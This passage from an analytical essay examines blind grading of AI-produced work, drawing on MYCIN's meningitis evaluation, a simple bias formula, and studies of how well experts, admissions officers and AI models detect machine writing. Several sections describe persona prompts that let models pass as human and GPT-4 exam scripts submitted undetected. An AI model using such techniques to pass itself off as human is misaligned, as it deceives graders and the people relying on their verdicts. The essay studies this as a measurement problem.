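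These failures contrast with Jones and Bergen's results, where a persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. The results probably differ mainly because of who did the judging. Jones and Bergen's judges were people reading a few short messages, whereas Wang and Pagan used programs that can pick up small regularities across thousands of texts. GPTZero's results on Jones and Bergen's conversations fit this explanation. Wang and Pagan also tested models well behind the current ones, and most of Pagan's were small, so a newer model might do better. The passes show that models can fool ordinary readers, which is a lower standard than writing as people do.

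### From a chat to a graded test

Most graders are people, so fooling people may be enough. But Jones and Bergen's results also show that the ability to pass as human is separate from general ability. GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games with one prompt and 73% with another, though its knowledge was the same. Both prompts told it to pass as human, but only the second told it what sort of human to be. Bergen, quoted by UC San Diego, suggests that models can appear human but are less good at working out how to do it.

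ChatGPT 5.2 may have been better at this. Segersven and Henttonen gave it the description of the game that the human players received and asked it to write its own role prompt. They added only a rule that its answers should be about as long as the human's. If a model can write its own persona, the organisers of a test need to do little more than ask for one. They do still need to ask, because a system that receives only the brief has not been told to pass as human, and its ordinary style may well give it away.

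Graded work would also need a different persona, because a slangy teenager would stand out among law professors. The machine would have to sound like a careful expert, which none of these chat tests tried. Wang's results give some reason to think this might be easier, since the models did best with news articles and emails, which are more formal than blogs. But part of that success came from subject matter, because journalists tend to cover distinct topics and the programs used topic as well as style to recognise an author.

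Bergen says the models won in chat because they made mistakes as a human would, and judges took ignorance as a sign of a real person. In an exam, the machine can copy a human's tone, spelling and layout without losing marks, but it would lose marks for copying human ignorance or error.

The judges were also mostly laypeople. In Jones and Bergen's 2023 test, people who knew more about language models were better at spotting them, but in the three-party test this knowledge made no consistent difference. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts in AI or psychology, paying judges for accuracy, letting them practise with feedback, and running tests that last for hours. Graders also get practice, but usually without being told which of their guesses were right.

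Expertise in the subject may matter more than expertise in AI. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier Turing test among rock climbers, in which the model used climbing slang fluently and got the facts right, but its answers about fear and the discipline of training were unconvincing. A judge who had never climbed might not have thought to ask about either.

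## The view that blinding is for fair scoring, not for testing deception

On this view, organisers hide the source of the work only to keep the scores fair. A machine that everyone recognises fails Turing's imitation game, but it can still be scored fairly in a graded test. For example, the developers of a medical program in the 1970s evaluated it twice without blinding, found the results hard to interpret, and blinded the third evaluation.

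### Evaluators who knew they were judging a computer

MYCIN was a Stanford University program built to advise doctors on which antibiotics to give for serious infections. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter by members of the project, describes its three evaluations. In the first, which Edward Shortliffe reported in his 1974 dissertation, five infectious disease specialists from Stanford reviewed the program's advice on 15 patients with bacteria in their blood. Each specialist ran one case through MYCIN, then read printouts of its questions and advice for the other 14. Their approval rating was just under 75%.

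The team didn't know how to interpret the program's 75% rating. The specialists knew they were assessing a computer program, and there were signs that they held it to different, perhaps stricter, standards than they would a human consultant. The rating also seemed low for a program that was supposed to be an expert, but the study had no human respondents, so nobody knew what a real expert would have scored.

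For the second study, the team recruited ten evaluators, five of them from outside Stanford, and paid them a small fee. The first group had complained that they couldn't get a sense of a patient from a printout, so the new group received copies of the patients' charts. By then the team had considerably improved MYCIN's medical knowledge, but its approval rating was again about 75%.

These evaluators also knew that the advice came from a computer. One doubted that it had "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is", and added that you would have to see such a patient to judge. The objection about not seeing the patient applies equally to any doctor working from a chart, as the evaluator was. A grader who raises it only against the computer applies a double standard, although a single comment doesn't show that this lowered the computer's scores.

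The team concluded that the next study had to hide which advice was MYCIN's and show how human experts would score under the same rules.

### The meningitis study

In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues compared MYCIN's prescriptions with those of five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty, a research fellow, a resident (a junior doctor) and a medical student. A physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases of infectious meningitis from a county hospital's records. MYCIN and the people worked from the same written summaries and had to choose drugs before the laboratory had identified the cause. The people could consult any reference book and take as long as they liked. The treatments the patients had actually received made up a tenth set of prescriptions.

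Eight specialists from other institutions, who had all published on managing meningitis, then graded the prescriptions. Yu and colleagues put the prescriptions in random order and a standard format, and didn't tell the specialists that one of the prescribers was a computer. For each case, the specialists wrote down the treatment they would choose, then classed each of the ten prescriptions as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable.

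The table combines the first two classes as "acceptable". Each prescriber received 80 ratings, one from each of the eight evaluators on each of the ten cases. The last column counts the cases in which the patient turned out to have a treatable infection that the drugs would not have worked against.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases with at least five of eight evaluators approving | Treatable infections missed |
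|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Faculty member 1 | 62.5% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Faculty member 2 | 60% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Faculty member 3 | 57.5% | 4 of 10 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Faculty member 4 | 55% | 5 of 10 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 of 10 | 1 |
| Faculty member 5 | 42.5% | 3 of 10 | 0 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 |

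The five faculty members averaged 55.5%. MYCIN finished first, but only two ratings out of 80 ahead of the best faculty member, so it is safer to say that it matched the specialists than that it beat them. The student's low score suggests that the evaluators could tell good advice from bad without knowing who had given it.

They also often disagreed with each other. Reed Letsinger, a graduate student on the project, later calculated that two evaluators agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59% of the time. For one patient with meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone. Four evaluators had chosen the same treatment, but the other four had added a second drug, and they rejected MYCIN's prescription. They didn't know whose prescription it was, so they would presumably have rejected it from a colleague too.

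Letsinger found 22 instances in which an evaluator gave different verdicts on identical treatments for the same patient. Some evaluators seem to have reacted to differences in dose, which they had been told to ignore. The evaluators saw no names on the treatments, so names cannot explain the different verdicts. In an unblinded study, consistently harsher verdicts on the computer's copy of a treatment would have been direct evidence of scoring bias.

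Human scores also gave the team a realistic standard. Before the meningitis study, they had thought that doctors should not use MYCIN until a majority of experts approved its advice in at least 90% of cases. No human prescriber came close to that. Even the evaluators averaged only 70% when Letsinger scored their own recommendations using their colleagues' verdicts, and seeing the other prescriptions before settling on their own may have helped them. Chandrasekaran (1983), in *On Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Systems for Medical Diagnosis*, warned against what he called the "superhuman human" fallacy, and the 90% target looks like an example of it.

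### Why the 75% and 65% ratings don't measure bias

MYCIN scored 75% when evaluators knew about the computer and 65% when they didn't, but the difference can't be attributed to blinding alone. The disease, the patients, the evaluators and the rating form had all changed between the studies, and the meningitis cases were chosen to be difficult. Taken at face value, the drop would mean that knowing about the computer had made the evaluators more generous, the opposite of what the team suspected.

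The two percentages measure different things. *The Problem of Evaluation* explains the 75% as the share of cases in which a majority of the experts approved MYCIN's advice. The matching figure in the meningitis study is therefore 70%, not 65%. With only ten cases, one more approval would have raised it to 80%.

A similar slip appears in the chapter's claim that 75% was better than Stanford's faculty could generally achieve under the same criteria. The faculty had treated the meningitis patients, but MYCIN scored 75% on different patients. The sound comparison is within the meningitis study, where MYCIN and the faculty had the same cases and graders.

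The team didn't measure the bias, which would have required showing two groups of evaluators the same advice on the same cases and telling only one group that a computer had produced it. Neither account of the study mentions asking the evaluators to guess which prescriptions were the computer's, so it is unknown whether they would have recognised them.

The graders probably had few clues to which prescriptions were MYCIN's. A prescription is a list of drugs and doses, and when Letsinger grouped equivalent treatments, the ten prescriptions for each case reduced to an average of 4.2 distinct ones. MYCIN's list could easily match a professor's. An essay or a peer review gives a grader many more clues, so the blinding may have worked better for MYCIN than it would for a language model writing at length.

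Researchers still use much the same design. *Comparison of OneChoice AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Recommendations with Infectious Disease Specialists* describes a Lima study of an AI system that recommends antibiotics for urinary infections. Physicians agreed with the system's first choice about half the time. When they disagreed, a blinded outside panel usually preferred the system's recommendation. The panel saw only the disagreements, so its verdicts don't show which side was better overall.

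### Beauty competitions and clinical trials

Turing also hid the machine partly for fairness. He wanted to separate people's intellectual abilities from their physical ones, and said he didn't wish to penalise the machine for its "inability to shine in beauty competitions", or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. Typed answers and separate rooms made both weaknesses irrelevant. A scoring test can keep the separate rooms without requiring the machine to pretend to be human.

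The organisers have to decide which features of an answer should affect its score. A tidy layout shouldn't earn marks in a test of legal knowledge, but it might well earn some in a test of writing letters to clients. MYCIN could explain its advice when a doctor asked, and its designers thought features like this would matter as much to doctors as the quality of the advice. The study's standard format left no room for explanations. That was reasonable for a study of which drugs to prescribe, but it meant the study couldn't show whether doctors would want to use the program.

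In a clinical trial comparing treatments, an outcome assessor measures how each patient is doing. *The impact of blinding on trial results* explains that blinding the assessors reduces ascertainment bias, meaning differences between the treatment groups in how outcomes are measured and judged. Blinding in medicine often has nothing to do with imitation. A patient on a new drug isn't trying to pass for a patient on the old one, and the drug gets no credit if the assessor misidentifies the treatment.

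Researchers blind assessors even when blinding is hard to maintain. A patient who has spent months in therapy may easily mention it in an interview, yet *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions*, a review of 52 trials published in leading journals in 2023 and 2024, found that 44 had blinded their assessors. Researchers agree less about how much blinding affects the results, and *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching* calls the evidence from comparisons between trials mixed.

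### What the machine no longer has to do

If blinding is only there to protect the scores, whether graders recognise the machine doesn't count towards its mark. The organisers may ask graders to guess the source of each piece to check the blinding. If all the graders recognise the machine's work, the organisers leave its score unchanged, but they then have to ask whether it was fair.

The machine also doesn't have to claim to be human. MYCIN never did, and a system that won't lie about what it is wouldn't either. If graders can talk to the respondents, a grader might ask one whether it is a machine, but the organisers can tell all respondents, human and machine, to decline questions about themselves, so that a refusal doesn't show which kind of respondent gave it.

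The organisers can disguise the machine's answers themselves. Yu and colleagues put everyone's prescriptions in the same format after the prescribers had finished, so MYCIN didn't have to weaken its advice to look human. Having organisers do this is also fairer than leaving it to the machine, because a test of legal or medical skill shouldn't depend on how well a system imitates people. Reformatting doesn't hide how good the answers are or what errors they contain, both of which can give the machine away, but an organiser who wants fair scores can accept an imperfect disguise.

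### A simple model of the bias

A short formula shows why imperfect blinding can still help. Let b be the change in a score, in points, when a grader goes from no suspicion to certainty that a machine did the work. It is negative if graders mark machines down and positive if they mark them up. Let sM be the graders' average suspicion of the machine's work and sH their average suspicion of the human work, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

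Suspicion then changes the machine's average score by b × sM and the human average by b × sH. If the gap is the machine's average minus the human average, subtracting one from the other gives:

measured gap = true gap + b(sM − sH)

Suppose the machine's work and the human work both deserve 75 points out of 100, and b is −10. If average suspicion is 0.7 for the machine's work and 0.3 for the human work, the machine loses 7 points and scores 68, while the people lose 3 and score 72. The machine therefore appears 4 points worse. If a better disguise brings the suspicions to 0.55 and 0.45, the scores are 69.5 and 70.5, and the bias is 1 point. With the names left on, the suspicions would be 1 and 0, and the machine would lose the full 10 points. Both disguises are imperfect, but the first removes 60% of the bias and the second removes 90%.

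The bias disappears if either factor is zero. If b is zero, graders can recognise every piece of the machine's work and still score it fairly. Even very prejudiced graders leave the gap unchanged if sM equals sH, however high both suspicions are. For example, graders who were 90% sure that every piece came from a machine would take 9 points off everybody. That would be unfair if respondents needed a fixed mark to pass, but it wouldn't affect the comparison between them.

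An acupuncture trial shows why the second factor has to be a difference. *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) reports that all 42 patients who received real acupuncture guessed that they had, and 19 of the 21 who received sham acupuncture also thought theirs was real. The first result alone would suggest that blinding had failed completely. However, beliefs in the two groups differed by only about 10 percentage points, so they could have distorted the comparison only slightly.

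Muñoz Laguna and colleagues call this difference the Simple Blinding Index. When graders guess yes or no, it equals sM − sH. They calculate it as 0.14 for a trial in which cardiologists reviewed heart measurements by an AI system and by human technicians. With the invented penalty of 10 points, the machine would lose 1.4 points.

Bang (2016), in *Random guess and wishful thinking are the best blinding scenarios*, simulated clinical trials in which people's beliefs distorted their results. In one simulation, people who thought they had received the treatment reported an outcome 0.2 too high on average, and those who thought they hadn't reported one 0.2 too low. In each group, 60% guessed correctly, 20% guessed wrongly and 20% didn't know. The simulated bias was 0.16.

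The formula gives the same answer. If "don't know" counts as half, the average belief in having received the treatment is 0.7 in one group and 0.3 in the other, a difference of 0.4. Changing from one belief to the other shifts the outcome by 0.4, so the bias is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. When only the treated group could tell, the bias fell to 0.08, and when both groups leaned equally towards thinking they had been treated, it was zero. Bang built the effect of belief into the simulation, so these figures don't show how large that effect is in real trials.

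### Where the model could go wrong

The formula assumes that a suspicion of 0.5 lowers the score half as much as certainty does. A real grader might ignore every suspicion below 0.8 and take off the full 10 points above that. A modest improvement in disguise could then remove the whole bias or none of it.

It also assumes that b is the same for good and bad work. If suspicion lowers a mark by a tenth instead of by a fixed number of points, better work loses more points. Bang found that when the distortion grew with the outcome and the treatment worked, some bias could remain even though both groups held the same beliefs.

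Averaging across graders can understate the bias if those who are best at spotting the machine also penalise it most. Suppose one grader takes off 20 points when certain that work is the machine's, and has a suspicion of 0.9 for the machine's work and 0.1 for the human work. Another takes off nothing and has a suspicion of 0.5 for both. On average, b is −10 and the suspicions are 0.7 and 0.3, so the formula gives a bias of 4 points. But the first grader's bias is 16 points and the second's is zero, so the true average is 8. Organisers can avoid this mistake by recording each grader's guesses and scores separately.

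The formula also needs changing for tests like the one in which contract law professors chose between two answers instead of marking them. A small bias could decide many comparisons between answers of nearly equal quality, but hardly any between a good answer and a bad one.

### If graders recognise the machine anyway

Blinding is pointless in the extreme case where graders are certain about every piece and always correct. Their suspicion is then 1 for the machine's pieces and 0 for the humans', and the machine suffers the same bias as it would with its name on the work.

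Graders who often guess the source correctly may still be far from certain of it. The physicists who read research plans recognised 79% of the AI plans, but also took 28% of the human plans for AI. Treating these guesses as levels of suspicion gives a difference of 0.51, so the bias would be about half what it would have been with labelled plans. This estimate is rough because yes-or-no guesses don't show how strongly the physicists suspected each plan. Having to guess before scoring may also have made them think about the source more than they otherwise would.

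Blinding also hides which person or system wrote an answer. In the meningitis study, the evaluators couldn't defer to a professor or make allowances for a student. A grader who correctly spots a machine's essay may still not know which company's system wrote it, which matters if the test compares several systems. These benefits remain even if every grader can tell people from machines.

Blinding has drawbacks. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* lists the effort and expense, and notes that blinded trials are less like ordinary practice and are vulnerable to "code-breaking". Medical researchers know this and still use blinding, and Bang's simulations give some support to the idea that partial blinding can be better than none. But removing the names isn't enough to make the scores fair. If graders recognise most of the machine's work, the result depends on b, so b has to be measured.

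Organisers can also add a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so evaluators' feelings about computers can't affect it. Yu and colleagues, for example, counted the treatable infections missed. MYCIN missed none, but the county hospital's doctors also missed none, partly because they prescribed several drugs at once. They gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. Yu and colleagues still needed expert graders to judge whether a prescription was excessive.

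## How often graders can tell machine work from human work

Since the MYCIN study, researchers have tested how often people recognise a machine's exam answers, essays, medical advice and other work that experts grade. The results range from well below chance to almost perfect. Much of this variation comes from what the graders knew and what they were shown.

### Exam markers who didn't know about the machine

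In the summer of 2023, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues submitted answers written by OpenAI's GPT-4 to the University of Reading's psychology exams (*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, 2024). They used 33 fake student accounts to submit 63 scripts across five undergraduate modules, alongside 1,134 scripts from real students. Everyone took the exams at home. Three modules asked for four short answers, and two asked for a 1,500-word essay. The researchers barely edited GPT-4's text beyond removing reference lists and formatting the essays. Lecturers and trained PhD students marked the anonymous scripts as usual and did not know about the study.

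Graders flagged four of the 63 AI scripts (6%) as possible misconduct or poor academic practice, and only two of those flags mentioned AI. Excluding the four flagged scripts, the AI work scored on average just over half a degree class higher than the students' work, or a little more than five marks out of 100.

Scarfe and colleagues call the AI scripts "virtually undetectable", but they counted only what markers reported, and markers may have been able to detect much more. Nobody asked them to say whether each script came from a person. Flagging a script meant raising a concern about a student, so a marker who thought it 60% likely that a machine had written an answer had good reason not to report it. The university's marking software had no AI detector that might have supported the suspicion. Some markers compared suspicious answers with ChatGPT's or tried them in online detectors, so they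 were certainly thinking about AI.

No one can work out how often these markers would have suspected honest students, because some of the real students had probably used AI too. The 6% is best read as a minimum for busy, unwarned markers judging a model now more than three years old. In most blind human-versus-machine tests, by contrast, the graders know a machine is taking part.

People can be much better at recognising a machine when they know they might encounter one. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies published in 2025 and 2026. In one of them, participants who had been warned that they might be chatting to a machine identified their partner correctly 85% of the time, against 52% for those who hadn't. That study had only 21 participants and used live conversation, so the size of the effect could be quite different for written exams.

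### Game-theory problems in a uniform style

Golub, Liang and Siniscalchi (2026), in *Human or Machine? Assessing AI's Ability to Generate Game-Theory Questions*, told evaluators that AI had written some of the undergraduate exam and homework problems they were given, and paid them for spotting those problems. Instructors at five American universities supplied the human problems. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the rest, using either a short prompt or a 277-line prompt with instructions to pass for a human professor. A second AI model then rewrote every problem in the same voice, so that evaluators would have to judge by content. The final set had 90 human problems and 90 from each prompt.

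The 67 evaluators were 35 economics PhD students and 32 undergraduates who had taken a game theory course. Each classified 40 problems as written by a human or a machine, and earned 50 cents for every correct answer. Roughly half the problems were written by humans. Some evaluators also saw a solution to each problem. The same AI model wrote all the solutions, so their style could not show whether a human or a machine had written the problem.

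On average, the evaluators were right 50.9% of the time. The best got 70% and the worst 30%, which is about the spread you would expect if all 67 had guessed at random. The PhD students, at 49.9%, did no better than the undergraduates, at 52.0%. Evaluators answered "human" more often than "AI", mistaking 55% of the AI problems for human ones and 43% of the human problems for AI ones.

Even if individuals cannot tell human problems from AI ones, their combined answers may contain a faint signal. To look for one, Golub and colleagues pooled all 2,680 answers and ran a randomisation test. The test keeps the answers fixed, shuffles the true "human" and "AI" labels among the problems, and counts how many answers would have been right under the shuffled labels. It repeats this 10,000 times. If human and AI problems are really alike, the true labels should match the answers no better than a typical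 shuffle does. The p-value is the share of shuffles that match the answers at least as well as the true labels do. One advantage of the test is that nobody has to decide in advance what a good problem looks like or which cues count.

Fewer than 2% of shuffles did as well as the true labels (pooled p = 0.014). Accuracy rose to 53.4% (p = 0.0006) when Golub and colleagues counted only medium- and high-confidence answers from evaluators who saw solutions. Confident answers from evaluators who had not seen solutions were right exactly half the time. Golub and colleagues conclude that the AI problems require different reasoning from the human ones, and that this difference becomes visible only when somebody solves them.

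However, these p-values look too small. With equal numbers of human and AI labels, the shuffles should average 50%, but in the pooled test they averaged 48.8%. This is probably because the pooled set has 180 AI problems and only 90 human ones, so most of the shuffled labels are "AI", while the evaluators answered "human" more often than "AI". But each evaluator saw about as many human problems as AI ones, so someone who guessed would still score 50%. Compared with 50%, the result is unremarkable, since a fair coin tossed 2,680 times would do at least as well about 18% of the time.

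The tests that used one prompt at a time avoid this problem. For evaluators who saw solutions, they gave p-values of 0.105 with the long prompt and 0.488 with the short one, which are little evidence of a signal, yet the test that combined the two groups gave 0.002. For the confident answers with solutions, the coin-tossing calculation gives a p-value of about 0.02 instead of 0.0006, which is still weak evidence of a signal.

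Golub and colleagues found better evidence that the problems differ by training a simple statistical classifier on nine measurable features, including the number of words, equations and sub-questions. On problems it hadn't seen, the classifier was right 70% of the time for the long prompt and 67% for the short one. The most consistent feature was the length of the solution relative to the problem. Human problems had 2.27 words of solution per word of problem, compared with 1.96 for the short prompt and 1.66 for the long one. The instruction to pass for a professor therefore seems to have made GPT-5's problems slightly easier to identify.

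The classifier had an advantage over the evaluators because it learned from labelled examples, while they never found out which of their answers were right. The evaluators were students, and an instructor with long experience of writing exams might notice more.

### Admissions officers and an uncertain answer key

The admissions officers described earlier were better than chance at spotting AI essays. For *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel gave five officers from a public policy master's programme a set of 100 real essays, half of them apparently by AI, and asked them to rate on a six-point scale how strongly they suspected AI use. All the essays answered the same question, and the two halves came from applicants with similar backgrounds. Four officers read every essay and the fifth read 60, which gave 460 ratings.

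The officers' ratings had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 0.75. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen AI essay has a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen human essay, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The AUC suits ratings that come in degrees because, unlike a percentage of correct answers, it doesn't depend on how suspicious an officer has to be before calling an essay AI.

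The officers' ratings differed a good deal. One officer gave nearly every essay a 2, "moderately likely human", whether a person or a machine had written it. That officer may have been unable to tell the essays apart or unwilling to accuse anybody. The other four probably did somewhat better than the overall figure.

Nobody knows for certain who wrote these essays, since they came from real applicants who had promised not to use AI. The researchers treated the labels from GPTZero, the commercial detector, as correct. GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay for only about 0.8% of applicants from before ChatGPT, so its AI labels are probably reliable. Its human labels are less certain, because nobody could check how many AI essays it had missed.

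Random mistakes in the labels would understate the officers' accuracy. But if GPTZero and the officers missed the same AI essays, perhaps because the applicants had edited them well, the labels would overstate it. The organisers of a blind test don't have this problem because they know the true sources.

### Readers who use AI for their own writing

Some people are far better at recognising machine writing than admissions officers or economics students. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired freelancers to read English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from American newspapers and magazines. AI models wrote the other half to the same titles and about the same lengths, so the freelancers could not identify them by topic or length.

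Four readers who seldom used AI, or never used it for writing, recognised 57% of the AI articles but also mistook just over half of the human articles for AI. They were guessing, though they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. Five readers who often used AI to write or edit recognised 93% of the AI articles in the same batch and mistook about 4% of the human ones for AI. Nobody had trained them or told them which answers were right.

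The five experienced readers then judged four more batches, making 300 articles in all. The table shows the percentage of AI articles each reader recognised. In the "paraphrased" batch, an AI model had reworded the articles, and in the "humanised" batch, the prompt told the model how to avoid sounding like AI.

| Reader | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, humanised |
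|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 90% |
| 2 | 97% | 80% | 87% | 90% | 87% |
| 3 | 87% | 100% | 93% | 17% | 0% |
| 4 | 90% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| Majority of the five | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |

The majority vote was wrong about only one of the 300 articles, an AI article judged to be human. Individual readers were less reliable. Reader 3 recognised most of the articles by the older models, but only 17% of the ordinary articles by OpenAI's o1-pro, a new model at the time, and none of the humanised ones. Russell and colleagues say this reader relied too much on informality as a sign of human writing. Reader 2 mistook 30% of the human articles in the Claude batch for AI writing.

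The two groups also looked for different things. Inexperienced readers treated any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI and thought that people wrote more grammatically than machines. Experienced readers knew which words AI models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial", and that people make more grammatical mistakes. They also noticed formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic conclusions.

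Five readers is a small sample, and Russell and colleagues recruited four of them because their backgrounds resembled that of one reader who had done extremely well. The models are also old now. But the gap between the two groups is too big to be luck, and it doesn't seem to depend on knowing the subject. A law professor who drafts with AI every day might recognise a machine's answer when a more distinguished colleague can't. However, these readers only had to identify machine writing, while a grader also has to judge the quality of the work.

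### Experts judging work in their own field

The best match for a blind graded test is Guo, Lai and colleagues' *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026). Six senior British diabetes specialists wrote answers to 144 questions from patients about their glucose readings, and a system built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 answered the same questions. The specialists then graded the anonymous answers, except their own, and guessed whether each came from a clinician or an AI, with "not sure" as an option.

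The six graders named the source correctly in 80.7% of 864 ratings, got it wrong in 11.6% and were unsure in the rest. When they made a definite guess, they were right 87.5% of the time. Five of them were right in 82% to 100% of their definite guesses, and the sixth was right in 50%.

The AI's answers were easy to spot partly because they were long, averaging 211 words against the clinicians' 73. The researchers had suggested that the clinicians write 150 to 250 words, but most wrote much less, and one averaged fewer than 40. Graders saw the AI's answer alongside clinicians' answers to the same question, so they could often have identified it by picking the longest. The study therefore shows that removing names can do little to hide which answer is the machine's if the formats differ, but it can't show whether the specialists would have recognised GPT-5.1 by its medical advice alone.

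Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) got a very different result in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, using work that leaves little room for style. Two physicians graded lists of possible diagnoses for 79 emergency patients. Two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o, had written some of the lists, and two other physicians had written the rest. For about 84% of the lists, each grader said they couldn't tell who the author was. One grader named the source correctly for 14.8% of the lists and the other for 2.7%.

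Brodeur and colleagues conclude that the blinding worked, and for most of the lists it clearly did. But if the percentages are shares of all the lists, the first grader was right in about nine of every ten guesses, and the second in fewer than two. A low overall rate of recognition can therefore include a few lists that one grader recognised with good reason.

Graders can also be wrong more often than chance would predict. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), five physicians read pairs of case discussions, one by an AI system called CaBot and one by the doctor who had discussed the case for the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They identified the source correctly for 16 of 62 texts (26%), when guessing would have given about half. One physician said CaBot's text had "human speech patterns" and thought the doctor's text sounded like AI.

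A score that far below chance means that the physicians could tell the texts apart but had the labels the wrong way round. Reversing every guess would have made them right nearly three-quarters of the time. In a graded test, graders who made the same mistake would mostly suspect the human respondents of being machines, and a grader who disliked AI would mark down the humans' answers. An organiser who looked only for accuracy above 50% would miss the problem.

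Most other experts have done little better than chance. Ramos calculates an average accuracy of 58%, weighted by the number of raters, for studies of personal statements, manuscripts and essays. Twenty oral surgeons correctly classified 54% of full-length manuscripts in their own field, and 17 members of medical school admissions committees correctly classified 56% of personal statements. But two people who rated applicants to a physical therapy programme identified AI statements with 97% and 99% accuracy.

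Ramos's statistics probably slightly understate raters' ability. His confidence intervals treat the number of raters as the sample size, regardless of how many texts each rater judged. With two raters, even a perfect score would give an interval reaching down to about 34%, so the physical therapy raters don't count as significantly better than chance. The average of 58% doesn't depend on those intervals, and it is a fair summary of how experts perform when they weren't selected for their experience with AI.

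### When the grader is a program

Programs now recognise AI work much better than most people do. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave AI models one text at a time and asked whether a person or an AI had written the prose and which had come up with the ideas (the claims, events and organisation). On a sample of 860 documents, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was 94% accurate about prose and 97% accurate about ideas. GPT-4o, released in 2024, was only 55% and 54% accurate. The newer models rarely mistake human prose for AI prose. In a larger set, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did so for one of 9,687 human documents.

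The result for ideas matters most for blind grading, because organisers can rewrite prose but have to leave the content alone. When people wrote stories in their own words from an AI's ideas, Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas to AI in 98% of the stories, while other leading models did so in 30% to 80%. Fable 5.2 also recognised human ideas in 99% of texts that an AI had written or edited. Some of those texts had been edited only very lightly, so the figure may be lower for work that an AI has completely rewritten. Even so, a program may be able to identify the machine's work when a uniform style hides it from human graders.

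A program may also recognise individual human respondents. Desai and colleagues tested Fable 5.2 on about 15,000 peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. Who wrote each review had never been made public. Without a list of candidates, Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55% of the reviews. It did best with people whose writing it had probably seen often in training. If well-published experts write the human answers in a test, a program grading those answers could identify who wrote them.

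In all these experiments, the prompt asked the model to identify the source. A model told only to score an answer may not look for cues to its source. Models were also more accurate when asked for the evidence first, which suggests that they recognise the source less often when they aren't looking for cues. But leaving the names out of the prompt doesn't guarantee that a model is blind to the source.

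### Length and uniform style

A longer text gives a grader more chances to notice something. This may be why the diagnosis lists revealed so little about who wrote them, and why Fable 5.2 named the author of 68% of ordinary peer reviews in one collection but only 31% of the much shorter summaries by senior reviewers. The comparison between reviews and summaries is weak, because only two people wrote the summaries. Length isn't enough by itself, as the oral surgeons had about 2,500 words to go on and still did little better than chance. But if the machine's answers differ in length from the humans' answers, that difference can identify the machine even when every answer is short and the grader knows nothing about AI prose.

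Rewriting all the work in one style should make the machine's work harder to identify, and the results fit this. The economics students, who read rewritten problems, were right about 51% of the time, while the diabetes specialists, who read unedited answers, were right on 87.5% of their definite guesses. But the groups also differed in their expertise, the kind of work they read and the model that produced it. Golub and colleagues didn't test the original problems, so we don't know how much of the difference is due to the rewriting.

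Rewriting only the machine's work may do little to hide it. In Russell and colleagues' experiment, the majority vote was still right about every article after an AI had paraphrased the AI ones, since the paraphrases were also AI prose. If an AI rewrites the human work too, both have the habits of AI prose, and graders can no longer use those habits to recognise the machine's work.

### Seeing many items from one respondent

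Most of these figures are for guesses about a single piece of work. In a graded test, a respondent may answer dozens of questions, and a grader who knows which answers came from the same respondent can combine the evidence.

Suppose a grader identifies the source of each answer correctly 60% of the time, and each guess is independent of the others. The grader reads 21 answers from the same respondent and goes with the majority. To be right, the grader needs at least 11 correct guesses, and the probability of that is

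P(at least 11 correct out of 21) = Σ C(21, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(21−k), summed from k = 11 to k = 21,

where C(21, k) is the number of ways to choose which k guesses are correct. This comes to about 83%. With 5 answers it would be 68%, and with 101 it would be about 98%. A cue too weak to matter in one answer could identify the respondent almost for certain over a long exam.

Real guesses aren't independent, because a grader applies the same beliefs to a respondent's habits each time. A grader who thinks that tidy prose comes from machines will take a careful human writer for a machine in all 21 answers. Reader 3 missed all 30 of the humanised o1-pro articles, and would presumably have missed further ones too. More texts would probably have made the physicians who mistook CaBot for the doctor more confident in their wrong answer.

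Suppose instead that the grader is right about 80% of the answers from half of the respondents, whose habits fit the grader's beliefs, and only 40% of the answers from the other half. The average is still 60%. After 21 answers from each respondent, the grader will be right about nearly everyone in the first half but only 17% of those in the second. That is about 59% of all respondents, slightly worse than judging from one answer, so the extra answers make the grader more consistent but not more accurate.

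Several graders can do better than one if they make different mistakes. The experienced readers' majority vote was right about nearly all the o1-pro articles even though Reader 3 missed most of them, because the other four used other cues. If all five had learned to look for informality, the vote would have failed. Graders who discuss the scripts before marking them could recognise a machine that each would have missed alone, or persuade each other to make the same mistake.

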